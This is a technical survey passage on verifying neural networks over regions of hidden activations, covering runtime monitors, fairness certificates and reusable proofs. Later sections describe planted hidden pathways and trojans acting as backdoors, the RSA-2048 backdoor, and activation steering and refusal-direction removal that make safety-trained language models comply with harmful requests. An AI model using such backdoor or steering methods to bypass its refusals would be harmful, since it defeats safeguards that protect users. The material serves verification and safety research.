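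Monitors that record a range for each neuron fit proofs better, because a verifier can start directly from a box. *Outside the Box* (2019) introduced box monitors independently, to detect unfamiliar kinds of input with little computation. A single box's main drawback, according to the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023), is that it includes the empty space between separate clusters of recorded activations. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) uses several smaller boxes, and a verifier can then prove the property for each one. Other monitors reduce false alarms by tolerating a few neurons outside their ranges, but the proof must then cover all the activations the monitor accepts, including those outside the original box.

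Some false alarms are unavoidable even if conditions never change, because a new input occasionally sets a record. Suppose that $N$ recorded inputs and the new one come from the same distribution. The chance that a given neuron exceeds its recorded maximum or falls below its recorded minimum is at most $2/(N+1)$, so with $d$ neurons the chance of a warning is at most

$$\frac{2d}{N+1}.$$

For 4,096 neurons and a million recordings, this is about 0.8%. The calculation requires recordings from outside the network's training data, since a network may respond differently to examples it was trained on.

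On a laboratory race track, small changes such as shifts in lighting caused too many false alarms. To reduce them, *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) uses IBP to bound the activations of every image that differs from a training image by at most $\Delta$ in each pixel, rather than recording only the training image's own activations. The monitor's box encloses these bounds for all training images. If the monitor warns, the new image provably differs from every training image by more than $\Delta$ in at least one pixel. The same construction works for changes of up to $\Delta$ at an earlier hidden layer.

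In the laboratory test, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors gave no false alarms but hardly ever warned about anything.

The construction also strengthens any proof over the box. Images within $\Delta$ of a training image provably have activations inside the box, so the result no longer depends on the monitor for those images. However, the box is larger, which makes the property harder to prove.

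A proof and a monitor together offer some protection against deliberate attacks. If an attacker crafts an image whose activations lie inside the region, the proof still covers those activations. The attacker would have to fool the detector instead, for instance with an image of a right-hand bend that the detector fails to recognize as one. A monitor cannot catch this error because the true direction of the road is not available during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from 2026, argues more generally that a monitor is only as valid as the representation it reads.

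To stay safe after a warning, the car also needs a safe action to take and enough time to take it. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues gives the example of a car that detects a perception error so late that even full braking cannot prevent a collision. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) splits the assumptions behind a proof into parts that separate monitors can check, and derives a bound on the chance that the system is safe although those assumptions no longer hold. The tutorial concludes that the field still lacks a rigorous way to design and validate monitors. It counts its own demonstration among the bad examples, because the demonstration tested a digit classifier on only one kind of unfamiliar image, pictures of clothing.

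### Proving containment for somebody else's classifier

Cheng and colleagues could not prove containment for realistic images because nobody can write down the set of such images. The set is easy to write down when each input is a row in a table, with entries such as age, income and occupation. Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, use this to certify that a model gives similar people the same decision. They divide the work among three parties. A regulator defines which people count as similar, for example those who match in every category except possibly race and whose numbers each differ by at most a set amount. A data producer trains $f$, which turns each person's record into a short vector. A data consumer trains a classifier $g$ on these vectors, without needing the original records or the definition of similarity.

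For each person $x$, the producer computes how far any entry of the vector can move when a similar person $x'$ takes the place of $x$:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{x' \text{ similar to } x} \|f(x') - f(x)\|_\infty.$$

If $f$ is a small ReLU network, a solver can find exactly the largest amount $\varepsilon$ by which any entry of $f(x')$ differs from the same entry of $f(x)$, over the infinitely many possible people $x'$ similar to $x$. The producer passes $f(x)$ and $\varepsilon$ to the consumer, who proves that the classifier $g$ assigns the same class to every vector within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$ in each entry. Together, the two proofs show that everyone similar to $x$ receives the same decision as $x$.

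In the experiments, $g$ was a logistic regression, which is simple to bound. It computes a score $w \cdot z + b$ from a vector $z$ and classifies by the sign of the score. Moving each entry of $z$ by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the score by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the decision cannot change if the score is further from zero than that.

The producer trained $f$ to place similar people close together. The table shows the effect on six datasets when similar people could differ in both certain categorical attributes and their numerical attributes.

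| Dataset | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, fair training | Accuracy, ordinary → fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% → 81.3% |
| COMPAS | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% → 63.7% |
| Crime | 6.2% | 63.3% | 84.4% → 81.5% |
| German | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% → 70.0% |
| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 80.7% → 80.7% |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% → 84.5% |

Containment holds in both columns of certified people, because the producer computes $\varepsilon$ the same way after either kind of training. But after ordinary training, $\varepsilon$ is often so large that the region crosses the classifier's decision boundary. Fair training makes the region small enough for the consumer's proof to succeed. The producer doesn't have to know what the consumer will predict. On the Health data, consumers trained classifiers for five medical conditions that the producer had not trained for,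 and certified between 86% and 98% of people.

The networks were very small, with at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and computing a certificate took about a second or less on average. The region also contains vectors that no similar person produces, so some people whom the model treats fairly do not get a certificate. A more serious limitation is that the consumer has to trust the producer's value of $\varepsilon$. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme fails if the producer ignores the definition of similarity or deliberately learns a discriminatory representation.

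*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) extended the scheme to photographs of faces. Pixel limits cannot express "the same person with a different skin tone", and exact solvers cannot handle networks of the necessary size. The paper's method, LASSI, uses Glow, a generative model that converts an image into a code and back without loss. The difference between the average codes of pale-skinned faces and other faces gives a direction in the space of codes. A face counts as similar to the original if its code lies on a short line segment in this direction, centred on the original's code.

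LASSI replaces exact proofs with randomized smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. The smoothed encoder returns the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, and the method bounds how far this centre can move along the segment. The smoothed classifier returns the most common class, and a large majority guarantees that this class stays the same within a certain radius. If the centre moves less than that radius, all the faces on the segment receive the same class. The guarantee applies to the smoothed networks, not the original ones. It holds with a probability of at least 98.9%, because sampling error can invalidate the encoder's bound with a probability of at most 1% and the classifier's with a probability of at most 0.1%.

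For a classifier that detects smiles, LASSI raised the share of test faces certified against changes in skin tone from 0.6% to 98.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. When skin tone, age and hair colour could vary together, the share rose from zero to 86.5%. LASSI also tested the certificates by classifying the faces at the ends of each segment. In 8 of 150 combinations of model and task, one certified face out of 312 had an end with a different class, which is within the permitted error rate.

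All this applies only to the faces that Glow places on the segment. A person might consider other faces equally similar, and Glow may be unable to generate some of them. Peychev and colleagues tested this on computer-generated pictures of simple objects, for which they had the true image at each of 15 orientations. LASSI certified 81.3% of the test pictures. The classifier gave different answers at different true orientations for 0.3% of the test pictures, and LASSI had certified none of those. Photographs of real people rarely allow such a check, because the same person can't be photographed with several skin tones.

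### Proving a region once and reusing it

In both fairness schemes, every person needs a separate region and a separate proof about $g$. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, first prove a property over a hidden region, which they call a template, and then look for input sets that it covers. The template's proof can be done without reference to any input. For each new input set, the verifier computes an enclosure up to the template's layer. If the enclosure lies inside the template, the property holds for that input set and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. This result is unconditional because the enclosure and the template's property are both proved. Otherwise, the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual.

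The templates are boxes because checking whether a region lies inside a box takes two comparisons per neuron, whereas checking whether one general zonotope lies inside another can take exponential time.

Fischer and colleagues first applied this to patch attacks, in which an attacker may change every pixel in a small square by any amount. A 2×2 square fits into a 28×28 image in 729 positions, and each position normally needs its own proof. The template came from a different kind of change, in which every pixel may vary slightly, and a patch attack changes a few pixels by more than this allows. Even so, the template region contained 61% of the patch enclosures after the first hidden layer of one digit classifier, and 83% after the fifth. Fischer and colleagues suggest that this happens because enclosures become looser with depth, which makes a large one more likely to contain a small one,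 and because networks tend to give similar images increasingly similar activations.

On a seven-layer digit classifier, templates at the second and third layers covered 94% of the patch positions and cut the average time per image from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. On small colour photographs, they covered about a third of the positions. Across all the networks tested, the speed-up was 1.2 to 2 times. For small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness, it was 1.6 to 2.9 times. Templates at later layers cover more input sets but leave fewer layers to skip. With a single template on the digit classifier, the speed-up was 1.08 times at the first layer, 1.83 at the second and 1.49 at the fourth.

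Reuse across different images is harder. Another experiment used up to 25 templates per digit and layer, built from training images and tested on images the verifier had not seen. The templates covered up to 61% of the new input sets, but total verification time fell by only 17%, from 292 to 241 seconds. More elaborate regions covered 65% but saved no more time, because checking them took longer. Each new image also still needs its own enclosure through $f$. The same approach could in principle link the blocks of a language model, if the enclosure of each block's outputs fits inside the region already proved for the next block.

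## Why do regions off the data manifold make bounds vacuous or meaningless?

The containment condition is a reason to make the activation region $S$ large. But a larger region includes more activations that no input produces, and the proof fails if even one of them violates the property. The activations that real data produce usually occupy only a thin, curved part of activation space, called the data manifold, so most of a simple shape such as a box or a ball lies off it.

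Let $R$ be the reachable set, meaning the activations that the inputs of interest actually produce, and suppose that $S$ contains $R$. Write $M(R)$ and $M(S)$ for the worst output over each set, and $B$ for the bound that the verifier computes. The excess of the bound over the truth then has two parts:

$$B - M(R) \;=\; \underbrace{B - M(S)}_{\text{relaxation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{M(S) - M(R)}_{\text{region gap}}.$$

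Neither the relaxation gap nor the region gap can be negative. The relaxation gap comes from the verifier's enclosures, and a better verifier makes it smaller. The region gap comes from the choice of $S$ and is the same for every verifier.

If an attack finds a point in $S$ with output $A$, the relaxation gap is at most $B - A$. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) evaluates its verifier this way, comparing the share of test examples the verifier proves with the share that attacks fail to break. When the two shares are close, the verifier is nearly exact, but the region gap can still be any size. Showing that the region gap is large would require proving an upper bound on $M(R)$, which is the kind of proof about real inputs that the proof over $S$ was meant to supply.

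If a verifier computes $S$ by carrying a set of inputs through $f$, a relaxation gap in the lower part of the network becomes a region gap in the upper part. The regions that Ladner and Althoff build from sampled activations avoid this, but they are too small rather than too large. At layer 6 of GPT-2, they were about five times too small to contain the computed outputs of the preceding block.

### A network small enough to check by hand

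Take an input $x$ between 0 and 1 and let

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1.5).$$

The network is safe if $y \le 0.2$. Neither $x$ nor $1 - x$ is ever negative, so $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = 1 - x$. Their sum is always 1, and $y$ is 0 for every input. The reachable set is the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

Each neuron takes every value between 0 and 1, so the smallest box around the reachable set is the whole unit square. Over this square, IBP gives bounds of 0 and 2 on $h_1 + h_2$ and an upper bound of 0.5 on $y$. The bound on $y$ is exact, because $y$ is 0.5 at the corner (1, 1). The relaxation gap is therefore zero, but the region gap is 0.5 and the proof fails. Branch and bound cannot fix this. No input reaches the corner, because $h_1 = 1$ requires $x = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$ requires $x = 0$. The unsafe points, where $h_1 + h_2$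 exceeds 1.7, form a triangle that covers 4.5% of the square and contains no real activation.

One remedy is to shrink the box. With a radius of 0.35 around (0.5, 0.5), the largest sum is 1.7 and $y$ reaches exactly 0.2, so the proof only just succeeds. But it covers only inputs from 0.15 to 0.85, so it does not apply at 0.9, where the network is just as safe.

Shrinking the box in the wrong place is worse. On the square where both neurons lie between 0 and 0.3, the sum is at most 0.6 and $y$ is 0, so the proof succeeds easily. But every real activation has a sum of 1, so the square contains none of them, and the certificate is true but applies to no input. The verifier reports the same success as it would for a useful region, so a certificate needs to come with its coverage, the share of held-out real inputs whose activations fall inside $S$.

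Adding the constraint $h_1 + h_2 \le 1.1$ to the full square restores the proof, because it removes the bad corner and lowers the maximum of $y$ to 0. The constraint also leaves a little room around the real activations.

| Region | Largest $y$ | Proof of $y \le 0.2$ | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | fails | all |
| Both neurons from 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.2 | succeeds | 0.15 to 0.85 |
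| Both neurons from 0 to 0.3 | 0 | succeeds | none |
| Both neurons from 0 to 1, with $h_1 + h_2 \le 1.1$ | 0 | succeeds | all |

Certificates can also cover almost no new inputs when the data is real. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) examined the usual practice of certifying a small neighbourhood around each training example. On a standard set of handwritten digits, these neighbourhoods contained 0% of the test images, while regions defined by which neurons are active contained up to 84%.

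### Boxes in many dimensions

The bad corner in the worked network combines a value of $h_1$ from one input with a value of $h_2$ from another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, study such recombinations because interpretability researchers make them deliberately to find out what a neuron does. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, for example, combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, well outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes has some recombination that falls outside it. A box built from each neuron's recorded minimum and maximum contains every recombination, so it includes unnatural activations unless the natural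 ones already fill a box.

Grant and colleagues give an example of a small circuit with four input neurons and four natural activations. One of its hidden units computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$. This unit is zero at all four natural activations, and the circuit's score there never exceeds 0.5. The smallest box containing these activations also contains the point (1, 1, 1, 0), where the unit is active and the score is 2. They use the term "hidden pathway" for a unit like this, which does nothing on natural data but affects the output once an activation leaves the manifold.

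A box with radius $\varepsilon$ over $d$ neurons has corners $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ from its centre, so the corners get farther away as $d$ grows. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this distance is 0.14 with two neurons and 2.77 with 768, the width of GPT-2, although no single neuron has moved by more than 0.1. The worst case tends to be at a corner. If $g$ were a weighted sum with 768 weights of equal size, an adversary who could reach the corners could change the output about 28 times as much as one limited to a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$ from the centre.

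We can see how this affects the region gap by replacing the worked network's two hidden neurons with $d$ neurons that are never negative and always add up to 1, as softmax weights do, and setting $y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + \dots + h_d - 1.5)$. The true output is still always 0. But a box that lets each neuron take any value from 0 to 1 has a corner where the sum is $d$, so the exact maximum of $y$ over the box is $d - 1.5$, or 766.5 for 768 neurons. The fraction of the box's volume where the sum is at most 1 also shrinks, from one half with two neurons to about one part in 3.6 million with ten.

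A ball has a weaker form of the same problem, even though it has no remote corners. If the real activations near its centre vary in only 20 of 768 directions, a random step from the centre has on average less than 3% of its squared length in those directions, so nearly all of it leads away from the data.

### What the right output would be

Some properties are well defined at every activation. In the worked network, we can check whether $y$ exceeds 0.2 at (1, 1), even though no input produces that activation. Other properties refer to a correct answer, such as that a classifier should name the right digit, or that a language model should refuse a harmful request and help with a harmless one. The correct answer depends on the input, so these properties are undefined at activations that no input produces.

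In practice, people usually take the correct output at the centre of the region and require it everywhere in the region. Latent adversarial training, for example, can require every activation in a ball around a harmful prompt's activations to lead to a refusal. This is reasonable close to the centre. Further out, the ball may contain the activations of a harmless prompt, for which a refusal is wrong. It may also contain points like (1, 1), which combine the marks of two incompatible inputs, so that no answer is right. A "violation" at such a point means only that the network's output differs from an arbitrary label.

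Proofs about inputs face the same problem. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications* would ideally cover all "reasonable" inputs, but it has no definition of that set. It instead uses small neighbourhoods of test examples and assumes that anything close to a valid example is also reasonable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that specifications across the field should cover only inputs on the data manifold, which in most cases has no precise mathematical definition.

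When a specification ignores the data manifold, the counterexamples can be useless. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) checked whether a digit classifier was confident whenever it chose a certain digit, over all possible images. The counterexamples were often random noise, but they became meaningful when a second network restricted the search to images resembling the training data. *VeriFlow* (2024) searched with a generative model of the data and likewise found atypical but recognisable digits.

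A person can look at an image of noise and reject it, as the experts did with the textureless road images that Cheng and colleagues obtained, but nobody can judge a list of 768 hidden activations this way. If a proof over hidden activations fails, the engineer usually cannot tell whether the counterexample corresponds to a rare input, an impossible one or no input at all.

### How language models behave off the manifold

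Much of the evidence comes from activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden activations to change its behaviour. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, for a model with randomly initialised weights, even after ordinary training, the probability that a steered activation exactly matches one produced by a prompt is zero. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so there are only countably many of them, and the activations they produce are scattered points in a continuous space. In tests on three small models, a token-by-token search recovered prompts from their natural activations but failed at the first token when the activations were steered.

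This result matters less for bounds than it seems to. Prompts produce only countably many activations, which have no volume, so even the smallest ball around a real activation consists almost entirely of points that no prompt produces exactly. Including those points makes a bound worse only if the network behaves worse at them than at the real activations nearby. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered activations are to real ones to future work, but when they searched for the prompt whose activations were nearest to the steered ones, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model behaved normally on it.

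*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that natural activations are robust to small perturbations, a pattern known as activation plateaus. A thin off-manifold margin around real activations may therefore add little to the region gap.

Larger departures from the data manifold do more damage. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a trade-off in which stronger steering brings out the desired concept more but makes the text less fluent. The steering vectors often have to be at least as long as the activation itself. Using a diffusion model to move the steered activations back towards natural ones improved this trade-off, which supports the view that distance from the manifold causes part of the damage. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds the same idea into a mathematical model by assuming that the validity of the output decays as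 steering gets stronger.

A region can leave the manifold while staying within the range of the data. Any convex region that contains two activations also contains the straight line between them, and that line can leave a curved manifold. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the straight line went far from the manifold, while steering along a curve fitted to the activations gave outputs much closer to natural ones. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same for predictions of numbers, where steering in a straight line from one average activation to another produced predictions that fitted the target distribution poorly. Even the smallest convex set around a group of real activations can therefore contain activations on which the model behaves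 unnaturally.

This makes some attack results hard to interpret. Ladner and Althoff built a convex set around the activations of versions of a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, each with one word replaced by a synonym. In this set, an attack on the language model Gemma 2 2B found a point where all four biological features dropped out of the eight most active features. This should worry a safety auditor who relies on those features, but the attack does not show that even one wording of the request has this effect.

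#### Natural and synthetic activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of natural and unnatural activations, in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They made one kind of synthetic activation by shuffling each coordinate separately among natural activations. A box built from each coordinate's recorded range would contain all of these. They drew another kind from a Gaussian distribution with the same averages and correlations between coordinates as the natural activations. They passed both kinds through the middle layers of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared how the length of each activation changed.

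Natural activations generally grew from layer to layer, while the synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer, this difference alone separated natural from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A region that captures every pairwise correlation can therefore still contain many activations that the network processes differently from real ones.

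However, Finlayson and colleagues also found that as the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth approached that of natural ones, which they interpret as error correction. If later layers pull a stray activation back, the final output may be acceptable even though the starting point was impossible. But these are typical responses to random samples, while a bound depends on the worst point in the region. A corrected activation may also end up in the wrong place. The same paper found separate areas for refusal and compliance in one Llama model, and pushing a single token's activation into the refusal area was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

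#### Hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for the worst points more deliberately. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they did not change the models' answers there. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to see which experimental results depended on them.

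The version closest to the corner problem uses a pathway that acts on 128 neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural. A box of recorded ranges for those neurons would contain all such combinations. Liu and Chen's detector forces later neurons back into their natural ranges and measures how much of the model's decision disappears. It worked well when individual neurons left their ranges, scoring 0.82 to 1.00, but its scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when only the combination was unnatural.

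Distance from natural activations was no better as a warning. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that worked through the model's own mechanism. Keeping $S$ close to recorded data would therefore not reliably exclude the harmful points.

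Optimisation made the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained an intervention on the pronoun task to produce a given answer, without giving the optimiser any information about the planted pathways. Even so, 81% to 100% of the intervention's successes relied mostly on those pathways, at least where the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. A sound bound must allow for every such pathway within the region.

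It is less clear how often such pathways arise when no one has planted them. In unmodified GPT-2 and the Pythia language models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one type of intervention on one grammar task. These figures may understate the problem because the check can miss unnatural combinations of activations. They also come from specific interventions, not from a search for the worst point in a region.

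#### Models after latent adversarial training

Mishra and colleagues used 572 harmful requests to test a model based on Llama 3 8B that had undergone latent adversarial training. A simple prompt attack succeeded on 93% of the requests with the ordinary model but on none with this one. Steering this model's activations succeeded on 91%. No bound over a region that includes those steered activations could certify the model as safe, however good the verifier. The result suggests a large region gap but does not prove one, because another prompt might work where the simple attack failed.

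In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) computed a "refusal direction" at each layer of a version of Llama 2 7B and removed it from the activations. At most layers, this tested how readily the model would comply with harmful requests. But at layers 2 to 4 an unusually large share of the responses were invalid, and at layers 2 and 3 none were valid. Latent adversarial training had perturbed layer 4, which may explain the effect there, but Abbas and colleagues have no explanation for layers 2 and 3. Whether such activations should count as violations depends on the property being verified, since a model that produces only gibberish satisfies "never gives a harmful answer" but violates "answers harmless questions correctly".

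### When leaving the manifold is worthwhile

As long as $S$ contains the reachable set, unreachable activations can make a proof fail, but they cannot make a successful proof wrong. Latent adversarial training deliberately uses activations off the manifold. Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs cannot produce every hidden state, and they think the method has potential for this reason, because the adversary can reach a failure without its trigger. To test this, they planted eight trojans in an image classifier, each a hidden trigger that causes a chosen wrong answer, and then trained the classifier further on clean images. They scored each method by how much it improved the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on images with a trigger. For small patch triggers, latent attacks gave a 68% greater improvement than attacks on inputs. For triggers that were natural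 objects or textures, the advantage was only 1.5%. Under some settings, latent adversarial training made a language model more susceptible to its trojan.

Interpretability researchers want to know how a model normally works, so to them a hidden pathway is an artefact, but to safety researchers it may be a backdoor. Liu and Chen's pathways were inactive on the benchmark prompts, but they might activate on others. The RSA-2048 model is the extreme case, because the activation that triggers its bad behaviour lies off the manifold of all recorded data until somebody publishes the factors. Checking only a region fitted tightly to recorded activations would therefore have certified this model despite its bad behaviour.

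Prompts can produce activations further out than those recorded from a sample of text. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) chose 50 random directions at each of seven layers of a 12-billion-parameter model and searched for prompts whose activations pointed along them. The optimised prompts got consistently further than 1,024 random prompts, though less so in the middle layers. An estimate of the reachable set based on sampled text will therefore leave out activations that an attacker could produce with the right prompt.

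How much a margin harms the network depends on what training has to give up to make the proof succeed. In the worked network, changing the threshold from 1.5 to 1.8 lowers the output at (1, 1) to 0.2, and the proof succeeds on the full square. Every real output is still 0, so this margin does no harm. But if the network also had to return 0.1 for another kind of input, with activations (0.8, 0.8), the original threshold would give exactly 0.1 and the new one would give 0. The network would then get a real input wrong in order to guard against an activation that never occurs.

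The University of Oxford's *Enhancing safety alignment in LLMs via realistic latent adversarial training*, a proposal for a master's project, argues that current methods often reduce a model's general ability because they do not check whether any prompt can produce the perturbed activations. The model then uses capacity to resist impossible attacks. To limit the loss, developers keep the perturbations close to known harmful prompts, which excludes activations that new attacks might produce. The proposal offers no measurements. Casper and colleagues found that latent attacks usually harmed performance on clean data less than attacks on inputs did, but testing the proposal's argument would require comparing latent adversarial training with and without a restriction to reachable activations.

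The downside is likely to be larger for a certificate than for training against an attack, because a certificate also requires good behaviour at corners that the attack never tests. A margin is worth having where some future prompt might produce the activations and the right output is clear, but not at a point like (1, 1), which $f$ cannot produce. In a deep language model, proving that an activation is unreachable would require a tight bound on $f$ itself, which current verifiers cannot provide.

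## How should the activation region be chosen?

Starting a proof in the middle of a network requires choosing a layer, a shape and a size for the region $S$. Each choice affects both the coverage of $S$ and the verifier's chance of proving the property, and increasing one usually reduces the other.

### Layer

A cut near the input leaves most of the network in $g$, so the bounds have many layers in which to loosen. A cut near the output makes the proof short but may leave little worth proving. Suppose that $g$ is only the last linear layer of a classifier, and that the margin of the correct class over a rival is $w \cdot h + b$. Over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $h_0$, the smallest margin is exactly

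$$w \cdot h_0 + b - \varepsilon\|w\|.$$

The property holds if this number is positive, whatever the earlier layers compute. An adversary at this layer pushes the activation against $w$, much as Jermyn's Surgeon could raise the score of a forbidden word. Jermyn would bar the Surgeon from only a few layers, even in large models, so that interpretability tools can check those layers separately.

Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trying several and comparing the trained models. They settled on the first layer after the convolutions in image classifiers and a fairly early layer in transformers, such as layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. In the image classifier, only an average and one linear layer follow, so the formula above gives an exact certificate with very little computation. In transformers, latent adversarial training seems to work best at early layers, where a proof is hardest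 because so many layers follow. The text classifier has 21 transformer layers after the chosen one, far more than general verifiers have handled.

Monitors usually use late layers, on the assumption that inputs of the same class produce similar activations there. *Outside the Box* tested combinations of the last three hidden layers of a digit classifier trained on only some of the digits. Monitoring the last layer was enough to detect unfamiliar digits when the classifier had been trained on most of the digits, but when it had been trained on few, monitoring all three layers detected more unfamiliar digits than monitoring any one of them. An activation region can also set limits at several layers. The proof then starts at the earliest of these layers and uses the later limits to tighten its bounds.

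*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) verifies guardrail classifiers, which screen text for a language model, over regions of the last hidden state before the classification head. Only the head has to be bounded, so the proof takes little compute, but it doesn't show which harmful prompts have hidden states in the region.

### Shape

| Shape | What a verifier needs | Unreachable points it admits |
|---|---|---|
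| Ball | One length calculation per linear bound | Steps in directions where real activations don't vary |
| Box from recorded minima and maxima | Two limits per neuron, which every tool accepts | Corners that mix values from different inputs |
| Box with limits on pairs of neurons | A linear program with many constraints | Impossible combinations of three or more neurons |
| Rotated box | One extra matrix multiplication | Corners along the new axes |
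| Convex hull | A check of every recorded point, in the few tools that allow it | Points between real activations on a curved manifold |
| On/off pattern at one layer | Usually a solver that can split on the remaining neurons | Active neurons with values of any size |

*Outside the Box* compared balls, boxes and octagons as monitors for digits. Balls were too coarse to be useful because they use one radius for neurons with very different ranges. Octagons, which are boxes with extra limits on the sum and difference of every pair of neurons, were tighter than plain boxes but took 121 seconds instead of 2. Boxes at four layers detected more unfamiliar digits than octagons at one layer, with fewer false alarms.

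Pairwise limits are more useful in a proof than in a monitor, because a single bad corner can make the proof fail. In the two-neuron network whose activations always add up to 1, an octagon fitted to the data removes the bad corner (1, 1). The limits on differences between adjacent neurons in the Audi steering proof take less computation, but they would not remove this corner, because the difference there is 0. However, an octagon over 4,096 neurons must limit about 8.4 million pairs, and it still doesn't capture relations among larger groups. If 768 non-negative neurons always add up to 1, the octagon contains the point where each is ½ and the sum is 384.

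A rotated box follows correlations without listing pairs of neurons. The recorded activations form the rows of a matrix $X$ with singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the data extend along them. The smallest and largest recorded values of each coordinate of $h' = V^{\top}h$ bound the box. Since $Wh + b = (WV)h' + b$, the first layer of $g$ remains an ordinary linear layer, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* stresses that the rotation adds no approximation. For the two-neuron network, the rotated box is exactly the segment of real activations. But when the data lie on a curve, a rotated box still has corners that contain no data.

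The convex hull contains fewer unreachable points than any other convex shape around the same data. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, rejected it because constructing it from $p$ points in $m$ dimensions takes on the order of $p^{m/2}$ steps, or almost five trillion for seven points in 30 dimensions. Those steps are for finding the hull's faces, which linear relaxation does not need. The formula $a \cdot h + d$ reaches its maximum over the hull at one of the recorded points, so checking each point is enough. The more serious problem is that a new paraphrase will almost never land in the hull, because seven points span at most six dimensions and their hull has no volume in a 30-dimensional space.

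Using several small boxes instead of one large one requires grouping the recorded activations. *Outside the Box* uses k-means clustering and adds clusters until the fit stops improving much. *Beyond Red-Teaming* uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method that does not need the number of clusters in advance. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) requires every face of a box to have a recorded activation near it. This keeps the boxes tight, but their corners can still be empty.

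### On/off patterns

A neuron activation pattern is a list of neurons that must be active and a list of neurons that must be inactive. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* builds one pattern for each handwritten digit. A neuron joins the active list if it is active on at least a fraction $\delta$ of that digit's training images, and the inactive list if it is active on at most $1 - \delta$ of them. The pattern does not constrain the other neurons. Lowering $\delta$ adds neurons to the lists, which shrinks the region. The table gives the published counts summed over all ten digits, out of 10,000 test images.

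| $\delta$ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

With $\delta = 0.99$, a verifier proved that a network with four layers of 256 neurons classifies every image that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1. The proof holds at any distance from a training image, and the pattern covers 84% of the test images of that digit. With $\delta = 1$, the pattern covers 99% of them, but the proof mostly fails. Even with the region restricted to images within 0.2 per pixel of one example, the verifier could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits. The patterns for any two digits also overlap at $\delta = 1$, meaning that some image follows both, whereas the verifier proved that no two patterns overlap at $\delta = 0.99$.

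These patterns span all the layers, so the proof has to start from the pixels. Every activation in the region therefore comes from some image, although the image may be meaningless. The patterns also save work, because a ReLU that a pattern fixes as active or inactive is linear, and the verifier never has to split on it. The saving would be smaller in most current language models, whose activation functions are curved on both sides of zero.

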